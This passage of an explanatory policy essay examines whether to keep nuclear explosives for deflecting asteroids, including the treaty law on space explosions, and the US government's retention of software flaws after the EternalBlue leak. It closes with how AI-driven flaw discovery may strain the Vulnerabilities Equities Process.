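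Smaller asteroids need less lead time. SpaceDaily's *Late time small body disruptions can protect the Earth* describes a Livermore study of an asteroid 100 metres across. The results were reassuring for all five orbits the researchers considered, even with the explosion only two months before impact.

But a bomb in storage does not help if nobody can launch it in time. Osburg and colleagues note that preparing a rocket tends to take at least a couple of years under current procedures, and the spacecraft needs preparing too. The Chinese researchers warned that no country can currently launch nuclear warheads into deep space, and that China would need new rockets that can launch at short notice. If astronomers found a comet four months before impact, a government with thousands of warheads might still be unable to use one.

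Keeping nuclear explosives is therefore useful in fewer cases than it first seems. They help most against an asteroid several hundred metres across or larger, with between about two years and a few decades of warning. For shorter warnings, a government would also need a rocket and spacecraft on standby. Such a system would be much closer to the launch-ready one that Sagan and Ostro feared someone might turn into a weapon.

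### The dispute over need

In a report to Congress in March 2007, NASA favoured using nuclear explosives against asteroids. Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* objected that the report emphasised the force of nuclear explosions and concentrated on large asteroids, which very rarely hit Earth. Four American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had recently called for a world free of nuclear weapons, and the article treated NASA's report as an argument against that goal.

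One of the article's objections was that nuclear explosions cannot be controlled precisely enough to prevent a deflected asteroid from returning to hit Earth a few years later. It proposed instead hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft and then, if necessary, correcting its path with a gravity tractor, which could also observe the result.

Osburg and colleagues give reasons to think nuclear devices are more controllable than that. Besides adjusting the distance, operators could speed the asteroid up or slow it down by exploding the device on one side or the other. A colliding spacecraft can often only slow the asteroid down, because it tends to be moving more slowly when they meet. The choice of direction could matter politically as well as technically, since a push that is too weak moves the impact to a different place on Earth, perhaps in another country.

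Newer simulations from Sandia give some support to the worry about precision. Moore and colleagues modelled X-rays striking three asteroids of different shapes, including Bennu and the elongated Itokawa, with a method more than 1,600 times faster than earlier ones. Rummler (2026) says in Sandia's own account, *Asteroid defense hits a lump in the road*, that exactly where the X-rays land on an irregular asteroid could make a huge difference. Gough (2026) reports in *Asteroids' Oddball Shapes Make Deflecting Them Challenging* that, according to the researchers, the surface's shape is often unknown. Defenders might therefore have to send a spacecraft to examine the asteroid first, which uses up some of the warning time. The researchers describe the nuclear method as "an option of last resort".

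Scientific American's other main objection was that nearly all the asteroids large enough that they might require nuclear explosives, which it put at 400 metres or more, would soon be found. Before systematic searches began, astronomers expected an asteroid that large to hit Earth once every 100,000 years. Once they had found 37% of these asteroids, none on course to hit, they expected one of the rest to hit once every 160,000 years. The article predicted that NASA would find 98% by 2020 if it met the goals Congress had set, which would leave about 80 undiscovered and reduce the rate to once every five million years.

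The search for asteroids has taken longer than predicted. Congress wanted NASA to find 90% of all near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but Byers and Boley estimated that most of those under a kilometre were still undiscovered in 2023. The share found is probably higher for asteroids above 400 metres, which are easier to see. The article's reasoning still holds, but its prediction that the need would virtually disappear after 2020 was too optimistic. It also did not deal separately with long-period comets, which a survey cannot find decades ahead.

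Other studies published in 2026 concern what a nuclear explosion could do at short notice. In *Nuclear Mitigation of Hypothetical Asteroid Threats in Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics*, Santistevan, Burkey and colleagues (2026) simulated a one-megaton explosion near an asteroid 160 metres across. They concluded that it would probably break up the asteroid in two of their three scenarios. In the longest simulation, the explosion fractured 98% of the material and accelerated about 97% beyond the asteroid's escape speed. An explosion 25 metres from the surface did more widespread damage than one at 10 metres because the X-rays reached a larger area.

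That run covered only 145 milliseconds but took 59 days on 1,680 processors. A government deciding whether to rely on disruption most needs to know whether the fragments would disperse safely, remain dangerously large or fall back together, and the run cannot show this.

A team led by Xiaowei Wang of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology studied explosions inside an asteroid. Tomaswick (2026), in *Nuking An Asteroid on Short Notice Could Save Us*, reports the team's results for a three-megaton device and an asteroid a kilometre across. An explosion in a shallow crater would change the asteroid's speed by 9.2 centimetres per second. If projectiles first dug a crater 30 metres deep, the change would be 30 centimetres per second or more. By the rule above, the deeper crater would reduce the time needed to shift the arrival by one Earth radius from about nine months to under three, though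 the rule is unreliable over such short periods.

*Chinese scientists find the best way to nuke an asteroid*, an article by Elizabeth Howell for Space.com, gives a higher figure of about 1 metre per second for asteroids nearly a kilometre across. Such a push would exceed the escape speed in Dearborn and colleagues' model, so it might break up the asteroid instead of moving it in one piece. The method also requires a spacecraft to put a bomb into a fresh crater while flying past at high speed.

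Most of this evidence comes from institutions that design nuclear weapons or build rockets, and they have an interest in the nuclear option. But the basic comparison does not depend on trusting them, because anyone can check that a half-tonne spacecraft cannot do much to a billion tonnes of rock. Claims that a particular device would work on a particular asteroid are harder to check, because they depend on the asteroid's structure and on simulations that nobody can compare with a real explosion. Osburg also warns that engineers designed most nuclear weapons for conditions on Earth, and that months or years of cold, heat and radiation in space could affect whether they work.

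Non-nuclear methods may also improve. China in Space's *China's First Asteroid Deflection Test Mission to Begin in Late 2027* (2026) reports that China plans to launch its own deflection test in December 2027, with one spacecraft to observe the asteroid. More tests would make collisions more predictable, but a spacecraft would still need an enormous mass to move a large asteroid quickly.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

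In early 2025, astronomers thought that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Their estimate of the chance peaked at 3.1% in February. Further observations soon ruled out an impact with Earth that year, but left about a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead.

The asteroid then became too faint for telescopes on the ground to see again until 2028. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it against stars whose positions they knew very precisely. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new measurements reduced the uncertainty by a factor of more than 30. By March 2026 astronomers knew that the asteroid would miss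 the centre of the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres. They also ruled out any impact on Earth for the next hundred years.

Two observing sessions removed the uncertainty that might have led governments to prepare a mission. Telescopes on the ground could not have done this until two years later. The asteroid was never going to hit Earth in 2032, so the observations prevented no disaster. If it had been on course for Earth, they would have given defenders those two extra years to prepare.

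Even then, they would probably not have needed a nuclear explosive. By the estimate in the table, a collision like DART's would shift an asteroid of this size by one Earth radius in little more than a year, although the collision might also break the asteroid up. A mission that reached the asteroid in 2029 or 2030 would still have had time to deflect it.

More such alarms will probably follow. De Wit and colleagues expect new telescopes to find many more asteroids tens of metres across, which fade from view before astronomers can determine their paths. More alarms could increase political support for a standing nuclear defence, even though most of these asteroids are too small to need one. Telescope time would do more than a nuclear defence to settle whether each is a threat.

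### Baum on the risk of war

Even if nuclear explosives are the only way to stop certain asteroids, keeping them could cause more deaths than it prevents by making nuclear war more likely. Baum (2019) examined this possibility in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. A risk-risk analysis compares the risk a policy reduces with the risks it creates.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, counts only the asteroid risk that remains after defenders have used non-nuclear methods. On that basis, nuclear deflection may be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare but could be extremely destructive.

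The effect on war is much less certain. Planetary defence could give governments a reason to keep weapons they would otherwise dismantle, as happened at least temporarily with the American components. It could also be a pretext for developing or testing new ones. Blanc, the political scientist among Osburg's co-authors, warns that data from a test in space could help a country improve its missile defences or anti-satellite weapons, which would be useful in a first strike. Rivals might respond by arming themselves, even if the original purpose was purely defensive.

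Blanc's warning applies mainly to testing nuclear devices or stationing them in space. Osburg and colleagues see no technical advantage in stationing them there, because a device in orbit would probably take a longer or less efficient route than one launched from Earth. A government could therefore avoid much of the danger Blanc describes by keeping its devices on the ground.

The opposite argument is that nuclear weapons prevent major wars by making countries afraid to start them. If so, a policy that preserves the weapons might save lives even if no asteroid ever came. According to GCRI's summary of the paper, Baum could not settle whether nuclear weapons reduce the overall danger by making major wars less likely or increase it by making those wars more severe. Baum judges that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall, but has "low confidence" in this.

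Baum later narrowed one of the concerns. GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, which summarises a paper he published in 2021, explains that planetary defence would conflict with disarmament only if the world had far fewer nuclear weapons than it has now. Today's arsenals contain far more explosives than asteroid defence would require, so governments could dismantle many of them without giving up that use. He still thought that using nuclear explosives against an asteroid might weaken the taboo against using them in war.

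The same paper describes the danger that a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. This danger exists whether or not anyone keeps bombs for asteroids. In 2018 an object released energy equivalent to 173 kilotons of TNT above the Bering Sea, and the US military assessed it as a potential nuclear event. Baum recommends alerting military and political leaders when astronomers detect an incoming object. Better detection could thus reduce the risk of war as well as the risk from asteroids, without the drawbacks of keeping more weapons.

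### How small a risk of war would cancel the benefit

Baum did not reach a precise figure for the overall effect, but the rough calculation below, which uses illustrative numbers, shows why the risk of war matters so much.

Suppose, using Sagan and Ostro's figures, that an asteroid impact kills 1.5 billion people once every 500,000 years, an average of 3,000 deaths a year. If stopping 10% of these impacts would require a nuclear explosive, and the explosive would always work, keeping one available would save an average of 300 lives a year.

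Now suppose that keeping it slightly increases the chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The benefit disappears if the added chance is *x* per year, where

*x* × 1,000,000,000 = 300.

This gives *x* = 0.0000003, or 3 in 10 million per year.

Suppose the chance of such a war is already one in a thousand each year. An increase of only 0.03% of that chance would cancel the policy's whole benefit. If the policy instead reduced the chance by the same amount, it would save as many lives through deterrence as through asteroid defence. Nobody can measure changes that small, or even be sure of their direction, so Baum's low confidence is reasonable.

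Completed surveys lower the benefit further. For asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across, Ord's estimate of the risk in the next century is a twentieth of the long-run average. Applying the same reduction here lowers the benefit to 15 lives a year and the break-even chance of war to 1.5 in 100 million.

The reduction may be somewhat smaller, because surveys also change which threats remain. They remove asteroids that would have given decades of warning from the list of possible threats, leaving undiscovered asteroids and long-period comets that could arrive with little warning, so a larger share of the remaining cases might need nuclear explosives. If that share rose from 10% to 50%, the benefit would be 75 lives a year, still a quarter of the original figure. Some of those cases would come too late for any device to help unless a rocket were ready to launch it.

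This calculation applies to a policy that makes nuclear explosives available when they otherwise would not be. The retained American components are a different case, because the United States has a large arsenal anyway. Osburg and colleagues found that existing devices could handle the most probable threats, which would require less than one megaton. The stored parts add protection only if they could do something the other weapons could not, such as produce a much larger explosion. Outsiders cannot judge whether that is true, because the warhead has not been named. But a few sealed parts in a country with thousands of warheads probably add very little to the risk of war.

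Keeping nuclear explosives for use against asteroids would become both more useful and more dangerous if the nuclear powers disarmed. Dearborn and colleagues pointed out that as stockpiles shrink, defenders need more warning to allow time to prepare or make a suitable explosive. Keeping a few devices would save that time, but in a nearly disarmed world they could be enough to threaten every other country.

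## Who may authorise a nuclear explosion in space

A country that keeps nuclear explosives for use against asteroids may still have no right to explode one in space. Two Cold War treaties restrict such explosions, although their negotiators were worried about the arms race rather than asteroids. The law professors James Green (2019, *Planetary Defense*) and David Koplow (2019, *Exoatmospheric Plowshares*) have examined what these treaties forbid and how a government might lawfully act despite them.

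### What the treaties forbid

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which all the nuclear powers have joined, forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. It does not forbid sending a nuclear weapon through space. Green finds it plausible that the superpowers wanted this gap, because their long-range missiles leave the atmosphere on the way to their targets.

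A rocket may therefore fly straight from Earth to an asteroid and explode its bomb on arrival without breaking this treaty. On Koplow's reading, some other methods would break it. Drilling a hole in the asteroid and lowering a bomb into it looks like installing a weapon on a celestial body. If a spacecraft flew beside the asteroid carrying a bomb in case gentler methods failed, the bomb might count as stationed in space.

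Some lawyers argue that a bomb meant for an asteroid is not a weapon. One of them, John Kunich, pointed out that the rock David threw at Goliath became a weapon only because David used it as one. Green replies that a bomb is more like a gun, which is still a weapon when its owner uses it as a paperweight. Koplow adds that if the owner's purpose determined whether a bomb was a weapon, any government could put bombs in orbit and call them asteroid defences.

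That dispute makes no difference to the other treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The ban extends beyond weapons tests because engineers at the time hoped to dig canals and storage caverns with nuclear explosions, and governments feared that rivals would disguise weapons tests as such work. The treaty's members, about 125 countries, may not explode a nuclear bomb beside an asteroid for any reason, or encourage or take part in another country's explosion.

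Two other lawyers have suggested that the ban might not apply to an explosion at an asteroid, because it covers only places under a state's "jurisdiction or control" and no state controls an asteroid. But Green and Koplow both point out that a state does control the spacecraft carrying its bomb.

China, France and North Korea have not joined the 1963 treaty. China could therefore explode a nuclear bomb beside an asteroid without violating the treaty, while the United States and Russia could not. In 1996 China signed a treaty that would ban nuclear explosions everywhere, but it has never entered into force, and lawyers disagree about how far it binds countries that have only signed it.

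Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the 1963 ban forbids keeping a bomb on the ground for use against asteroids. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, while its other members promise never to acquire or control them. That promise would make it harder for countries to share the work of a mission. Many space missions launch from Kazakhstan, for example, but Koplow notes that its treaty commitments prevent it from allowing a nuclear device on its territory.

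### Two bodies that can only advise

In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. That December the UN General Assembly endorsed the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a group of space agencies. Governments now coordinate planetary defence through these two bodies. Koplow describes the network as a loose confederation and says SMPAG has few resources of its own. Neither can order a government to launch a mission or permit one that would break a treaty.

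A team of legal and technical experts studied the law at the planning group's request and reported in 2020. According to the summary published by SMPAG (2021), a state must try to protect its own people, as far as its resources allow, but has no duty to help other states in any particular way. Byers and Boley write that governments have not agreed on who would check the science, assess the risk and make the decision. The network could warn that an asteroid was about to hit a country, and the planning group could recommend a nuclear mission, even if no one was allowed to carry it out or obliged to try.

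### Ways to make an explosion lawful

A government could withdraw from the 1963 treaty by giving three months' notice and stating that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Leaving the Outer Space Treaty takes a year but requires no reason. Green worries that even three months could be too long. But the 1963 treaty forbids the explosion, not the launch, so a government could give notice when it started preparing a rocket, and the three months would normally be over well before the spacecraft reached the asteroid.

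The greater harm would be to the treaties. When Koplow wrote, no country had ever left either of them, and a country that left because of an asteroid would be free of the ban for every other purpose too, at least until it rejoined. Koplow also thinks a withdrawing country must cite its own supreme interests, so a country in no danger could not withdraw to rescue another.

The members of the 1963 treaty could instead agree to suspend it for a single mission. This would require no notice, and the ban would apply again afterwards. But all of the roughly 125 members would have to consent, so any one of them could block the mission. Amending the treaty takes only a majority that includes the United States, Britain and Russia, and an amendment binds every member. That is easier in principle, but amendments tend to be slow.

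Most lawyers who wrote on the subject before Green thought that a state could claim self-defence. Green and Koplow both reject this. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and Green observes that an asteroid is not one. Self-defence also exists to excuse force against another state. Exploding a bomb near an asteroid is not force against a state, so the claim would not excuse the breach of the test ban.

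The UN Security Council has the clearest power to permit an explosion. If it finds a "threat to the peace", it can make binding decisions that override other treaties. Green is unsure that the Council would apply this phrase to an asteroid, because it has mostly avoided doing so for natural disasters. Koplow is more confident, and points out that in 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to peace and security. Koplow (2021) reports in *Legal Aspects of the Use of a Nuclear Explosive Device in Space* that the planning group's legal experts thought a binding resolution was the most appropriate route.

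The weakness of this route is that any of the Security Council's five permanent members, all of them nuclear powers, could veto a mission because it distrusted the country offering to launch it. Koplow sees some benefit in the veto, since an approved mission would have the agreement of the countries most able to carry it out. That agreement is worth having if there are years to negotiate, but much less so if there are only months.

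If nobody gives permission, a state could act anyway and plead necessity. Necessity excuses a breach of international law when the breach is "the only way" to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" and does not seriously harm the essential interests of others. The International Court of Justice has held that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain enough. Green likes the strictness of this test because it would allow a nuclear explosion only as a last resort and would not excuse testing bombs in space beforehand.

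The same strictness could make the plea useless in practice. Certainty about an impact may come too late for deflection, so a government that acted in time might have only a probability of impact to justify its action. The law tolerates some uncertainty about the future, but nobody has settled whether, say, a 10% chance would be enough.

Green and Koplow both want governments to settle more of this before an asteroid appears. Green proposes a new legal exception, limited to bombs launched from Earth against an asteroid that astronomers have confirmed is on course to hit. Large majorities of both independent experts and member states would have to approve. Koplow has drafted a resolution that the Security Council could adopt now. It would declare that a large asteroid on a collision course threatens the peace, but leave the decision about nuclear explosives until one was on its way. Koplow's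 plan could be put in place much sooner, but a permanent member of the Council could still veto the use of nuclear explosives. Green's plan would remove the veto, but governments might never agree to it.

### Asteroids as a pretext

Governments have reason to be suspicious when a nuclear power says it needs bombs for asteroids. In 1996, during negotiations for a complete test ban, China said it had to continue underground nuclear tests to be ready to stop an asteroid. According to Green, other countries saw this as a pretext for developing weapons. The treaty China then signed bans all nuclear explosions but allows a later conference to reconsider underground ones for peaceful purposes. Such a change would not permit an explosion beside an asteroid, but it might let a country test a device designed for that use.

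An inspector could not tell by examining a nuclear device whether it was meant for peaceful use or as a weapon. In a 1976 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union acknowledged that peaceful nuclear explosives and nuclear weapons use essentially the same technology.

One reply is that the law would not matter in a real emergency. Green quotes a Russian state space institute as saying that if an asteroid endangered life on Earth or threatened serious damage, any ban "would naturally be lifted". Koplow agrees that if a large asteroid were certain to hit soon, most governments would want whoever could stop it to do so, regardless of the treaties. Koplow compares this with NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which many people called illegal but legitimate.

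Governments would probably ignore the ban on nuclear explosions in space if an asteroid were certain to cause a global disaster. This argument is much less convincing if the impact is only possible, or if it threatens one region and other countries are safe enough to argue about the response. It also does not address the suspicion about China in 1996, when there was no asteroid to stop and the dispute was about preparing for one. If governments would ignore the ban in an emergency, they have less reason to weaken it now. The main exception is testing, because a government that ignored the ban only at the last moment would be relying on a device that nobody had tried in space.

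### When a failed attempt moves the impact

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit country B. Country A is in no danger, but it has rockets and bombs and offers to deflect the asteroid five years before impact. By the rule of thumb for small pushes, changing the asteroid's speed by 1.4 centimetres per second would move its arrival point by one Earth radius. If the asteroid is heading for the middle of the planet, this is just enough to make it miss, ignoring Earth's gravity. If the push is half as strong, the asteroid lands more than 3,000 kilometres from the original impact point, in country C.

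An example with invented numbers shows why B and C might disagree. Without the mission, the impact would kill 10 million people in B. A's engineers expect a 90% chance of success, a 5% chance that the mission does nothing, and a 5% chance that it moves the impact to C, where it would kill 2 million. The mission would reduce expected deaths from 10 million to 600,000, but it would also put C, which was otherwise safe, at risk.

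A's right to have the bomb does not depend on the asteroid. If A is one of the five recognised nuclear powers, C has no claim under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that A must give the bomb up, but this does not give A the right to explode it. B's request helps only a little, because in SMPAG's analysis a state that asks for a mission gives up only its own objections, and states that oppose the mission or say nothing keep theirs. A plea of necessity is also weaker than usual, since the mission might seriously harm C. The Security Council could still authorise the mission, but C would have a vote only if it were a member at the time.

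Authorisation would not settle who pays if the mission fails. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state took every reasonable precaution. A could argue that the asteroid, not the spacecraft, caused the damage. SMPAG's experts thought that the indirect link between the spacecraft and the damage would ordinarily be enough to make A liable, but that the case would be harder if something else had also affected the asteroid's path.

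A could therefore owe C an enormous sum even with the Security Council's full approval, or owe nothing for damage if it acted illegally but succeeded. Since A has no duty to help B, the fear of having to compensate C might be enough to stop it from helping.

Koplow suggests that a Security Council resolution could change the liability rules so that they do not discourage a rescue. But if the country that attempts the rescue does not pay for the damage it causes, a country it harms needs compensation from another source. The country under threat could promise to pay in return for the attempt. Koplow also mentions the possibility that all UN members could share the cost, using the formula that sets their dues.

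C would also want a say before the launch, because no payment could replace 2 million people. For example, C could reasonably insist on pushing the asteroid the other way if a failed deflection would then move the impact point across open ocean or thinly populated land, even if this required a larger bomb.

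## The hacking tools the US National Security Agency kept

As far as the public knows, nobody has ever stolen a nuclear bomb, so estimates of what would follow a theft are mostly guesswork. The evidence about hacking tools is better because the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computers, lost some of its own. The NSA found a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. It didn't tell Microsoft about the vulnerability because it wanted to keep using the exploit.

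### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Former officials told The Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. They called the intelligence it produced exceptional and said officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the Equation Group, a hacking team that many experts believe is part of the NSA. According to the former officials, the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download. Within a few weeks attackers had put DoublePulsar, another tool from the leak, on more than 200,000 Windows computers.

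The WannaCry attack began on 12 May. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files so that attackers can demand payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It infected more than 300,000 computers in a few days, and the attackers demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. England's health service estimated that it cancelled more than 19,000 appointments because of the attack. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, put the losses at up to $4 billion, though other estimates were in the hundreds of millions. The US government blamed North Korea.

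NotPetya followed on 27 June. It struck Ukrainian ministries, banks and the Kyiv metro, then spread to companies in many other countries. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, according to Tom Bossert, then the president's homeland security adviser. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

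EternalBlue did not cause all of this damage. NotPetya also spread through stolen passwords, so it could reach computers that had the patch. WannaCry could reach only unpatched computers, and its victims had had two months to install the patch. But hospitals and factories often delay updates because they cannot easily stop their systems. They would have had years to install the patch if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when the agency found it.

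In 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, found a similar Windows flaw, later named BlueKeep, and reported it to Microsoft rather than keeping it. Microsoft released a patch that May, and no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed. This is only one case, and people may have installed the patch sooner because of WannaCry, but the case shows that an intelligence agency can choose to give up a powerful tool.

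### How the US government decides

When a government tells a software maker about a flaw, the maker can patch it and protect every user, including the government's own offices. But the government loses a way into its targets' computers once they install the patch. It may want that access to catch spies, prepare military operations or deter attacks by threatening retaliation, and only some of these uses are defensive.

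US agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the Obama administration set up and the Trump administration described publicly in November 2017. "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a newly discovered flaw unless the government has an "overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

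An agency that finds such a flaw submits it to a review board with members from ten departments and agencies:

- the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury
- the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Office of Management and Budget.

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, also runs the board's secretariat. Members consider how widely people use the affected software, how much damage an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and whether users would actually install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence and operations, and whether the agency could get the same information another way. They also consider the effect on American companies and foreign relations if the public learned that the government had known about the flaw. If they cannot agree, they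 vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reviews the flaws it keeps every year.

Some flaws can escape this review. An agreement with a foreign government or a private seller may prevent an agency from revealing what it knows. In 2016, for example, the FBI bought a method of unlocking an iPhone, reportedly for about $1 million, and then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency could avoid scrutiny by buying access to a tool without learning how it works.

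The public learns very little about the results. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but it did not say how many it kept. When the charter came out, New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) welcomed the extra information about a process that New America had long regarded as highly secretive. The process is set by presidential policy. A 2017 bill would have written it into law, but Congress did not pass the bill.

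### Whether others find the same flaws

Keeping a flaw secret exposes people to the agency itself and to anyone who steals its tools. If a criminal or a rival government is likely to find the same flaw, each month of secrecy also leaves the public open to an attack that a patch could have prevented. The secret is worth less to the agency too, because the other finder may report the flaw and end its usefulness. In 2017, two research teams tried to measure how often flaws are rediscovered and got quite different answers.

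*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined 207 exploits from an unnamed private group of exploit developers, covering 2002 to 2016. Other people found and publicly disclosed 5.76% of the group's flaws in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

In *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a rediscovery when two independent parties reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. OpenSSL had the lowest rate, at 3.4%, and the others ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

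These numbers come from a revised version. Naked Security reported that the original, published in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the one-year rate at 15% to 20%. The original also suggested that flaws the US government kept might account for up to a third of all zero-days that attackers were using. Herr and colleagues removed that estimate in October, after finding that many apparent duplicates in the Chrome data came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice. They concluded that nobody outside government knew enough about the government's secret flaws to apply the paper's rates to them.

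The two studies' results differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY's developers chose flaws they could turn into working exploits, which may be harder to find than the ones people report to Google. The Harvard team used only serious flaws for most of its data, but did not require them to be exploitable. The results also differ because RAND measured how often the public found flaws a private group already knew about, while the Harvard team counted flaws found by any two parties, including Google's staff and an outside researcher.

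RAND's sample is small, and outsiders cannot check it because the data are secret. The Harvard data are mostly public, but duplicate reports usually stop once a patch is out, so the study probably missed some rediscoveries. Neither study could detect the case that matters most, when a hostile government finds the same flaw and tells no one. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made a similar point about the RAND study, which does not quite address the critics' concern.

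RAND's yearly figure may also make a new secret look safer than it is. A quarter of the exploits did not last even 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of under 6% a year. This is probably partly because a stockpile includes many older flaws that have already survived for years, while Ablon and Bogart noticed that rediscovery, when it happens, often comes within the first year. Some people in the trade expect exploits to last even less time. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, an executive at the exploit seller Exodus, put the average at about one year.

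The chance that someone else will find a flaw grows the longer it is kept secret. The NSA reportedly kept EternalBlue for about five years. Over five years, that chance would be about 26% at RAND's yearly rate, 44% at the Chrome rate and 71% at the Android rate. These figures assume that the rate stays constant, which neither study found. If a board reviews a flaw only once and then keeps it for years, the risk is much larger than the yearly rate.

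### AI and the pressure for reform

Both studies predate AI models that can find flaws in large numbers, such as Claude Mythos Preview. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find. This probably raises the rediscovery rate. Herr and colleagues observed that when a testing tool is widely available, malicious groups are more likely to use it too. The same should be true if attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code.

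Intelligence agencies can also use AI to find more flaws, but they may not be able to use them for long. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could leave governments with fewer usable exploits. A flaw that would once have lasted seven years might then last a few months, and a yearly review would be far too slow.

The US government's most visible response so far has been a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. An executive order called for it in June 2026, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is called Gold Eagle and is based in the Treasury, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*,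 found that experts thought the government had promised too much but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle has a conflict of interest much like the one in the Equities Process. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the officials the order put in charge include the director of the NSA. A company that reports a flaw so that others can fix it may therefore be revealing it to an agency that would like to exploit it. The order doesn't have to lead to the NSA exploiting reported flaws, but companies have reason to ask for a rule against it.

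The older process still needs attention. *After the Flood*, by Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (September 2026), argues that a coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to it. Daniel's view carries some weight because he oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Rapid7, a security company, has also called for an update.

### The dispute over keeping flaws

Rob Joyce, who released the 2017 charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator, had previously led the NSA's main hacking unit. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors" whom it might otherwise never detect. In a statement reprinted by Sauter (2017) in *Document*, he compared disclosing every flaw to unilateral disarmament, since rival governments and criminals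 would keep using theirs.

Defenders of this policy add that the government keeps only a small share of the flaws it finds. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Makers had repaired some of the rest before the agency told them. But the figure does not show how long the NSA used flaws before disclosing them, or how serious each flaw was. An agency could disclose 99 minor flaws, keep one like EternalBlue, and still have a disclosure rate of 99%.

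Critics of retention can find support in both studies. When the Harvard study first appeared, Herr told CyberScoop that the rediscovery rate was high enough that the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly. Ablon and Bogart set out the argument on both sides. Keeping a flaw looks reasonable if software is full of them, because attackers will find another and repairing one protects people only slightly. It also looks reasonable if flaws are rare and hard to find, because rivals are unlikely to discover the same one.

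The first half of that argument also supports disclosure, because if another flaw usually exists, an agency that discloses one can find a replacement and so loses little. The developers in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, although finding the flaw generally took longer. Ablon and Bogart suggest that an agency may need only a few exploits for each program and could report the others. This would be a safer substitute for a large stockpile, but it would not replace the few exploits the agency kept.

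A low rediscovery rate also doesn't protect against theft. If an agency has 50 secret flaws, then at RAND's rate other people would find and publish about three of them in a year, but a thief who copied the collection would have all 50 at once. That risk is a reason to keep the collection small, even if theft is unlikely and no rival would ever have found the same flaws.

The NSA still had EternalBlue after its tools were stolen, so the theft was harder to notice than a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared it to. The outside world learned of the leak because the Shadow Brokers advertised it. If they had quietly used the tools instead, the theft might have stayed hidden for years.

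An agency can also reveal a tool to others by using it. The security company Symantec later found that a hacking group linked to China had used a variant of DoublePulsar in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tool after observing an NSA attack.

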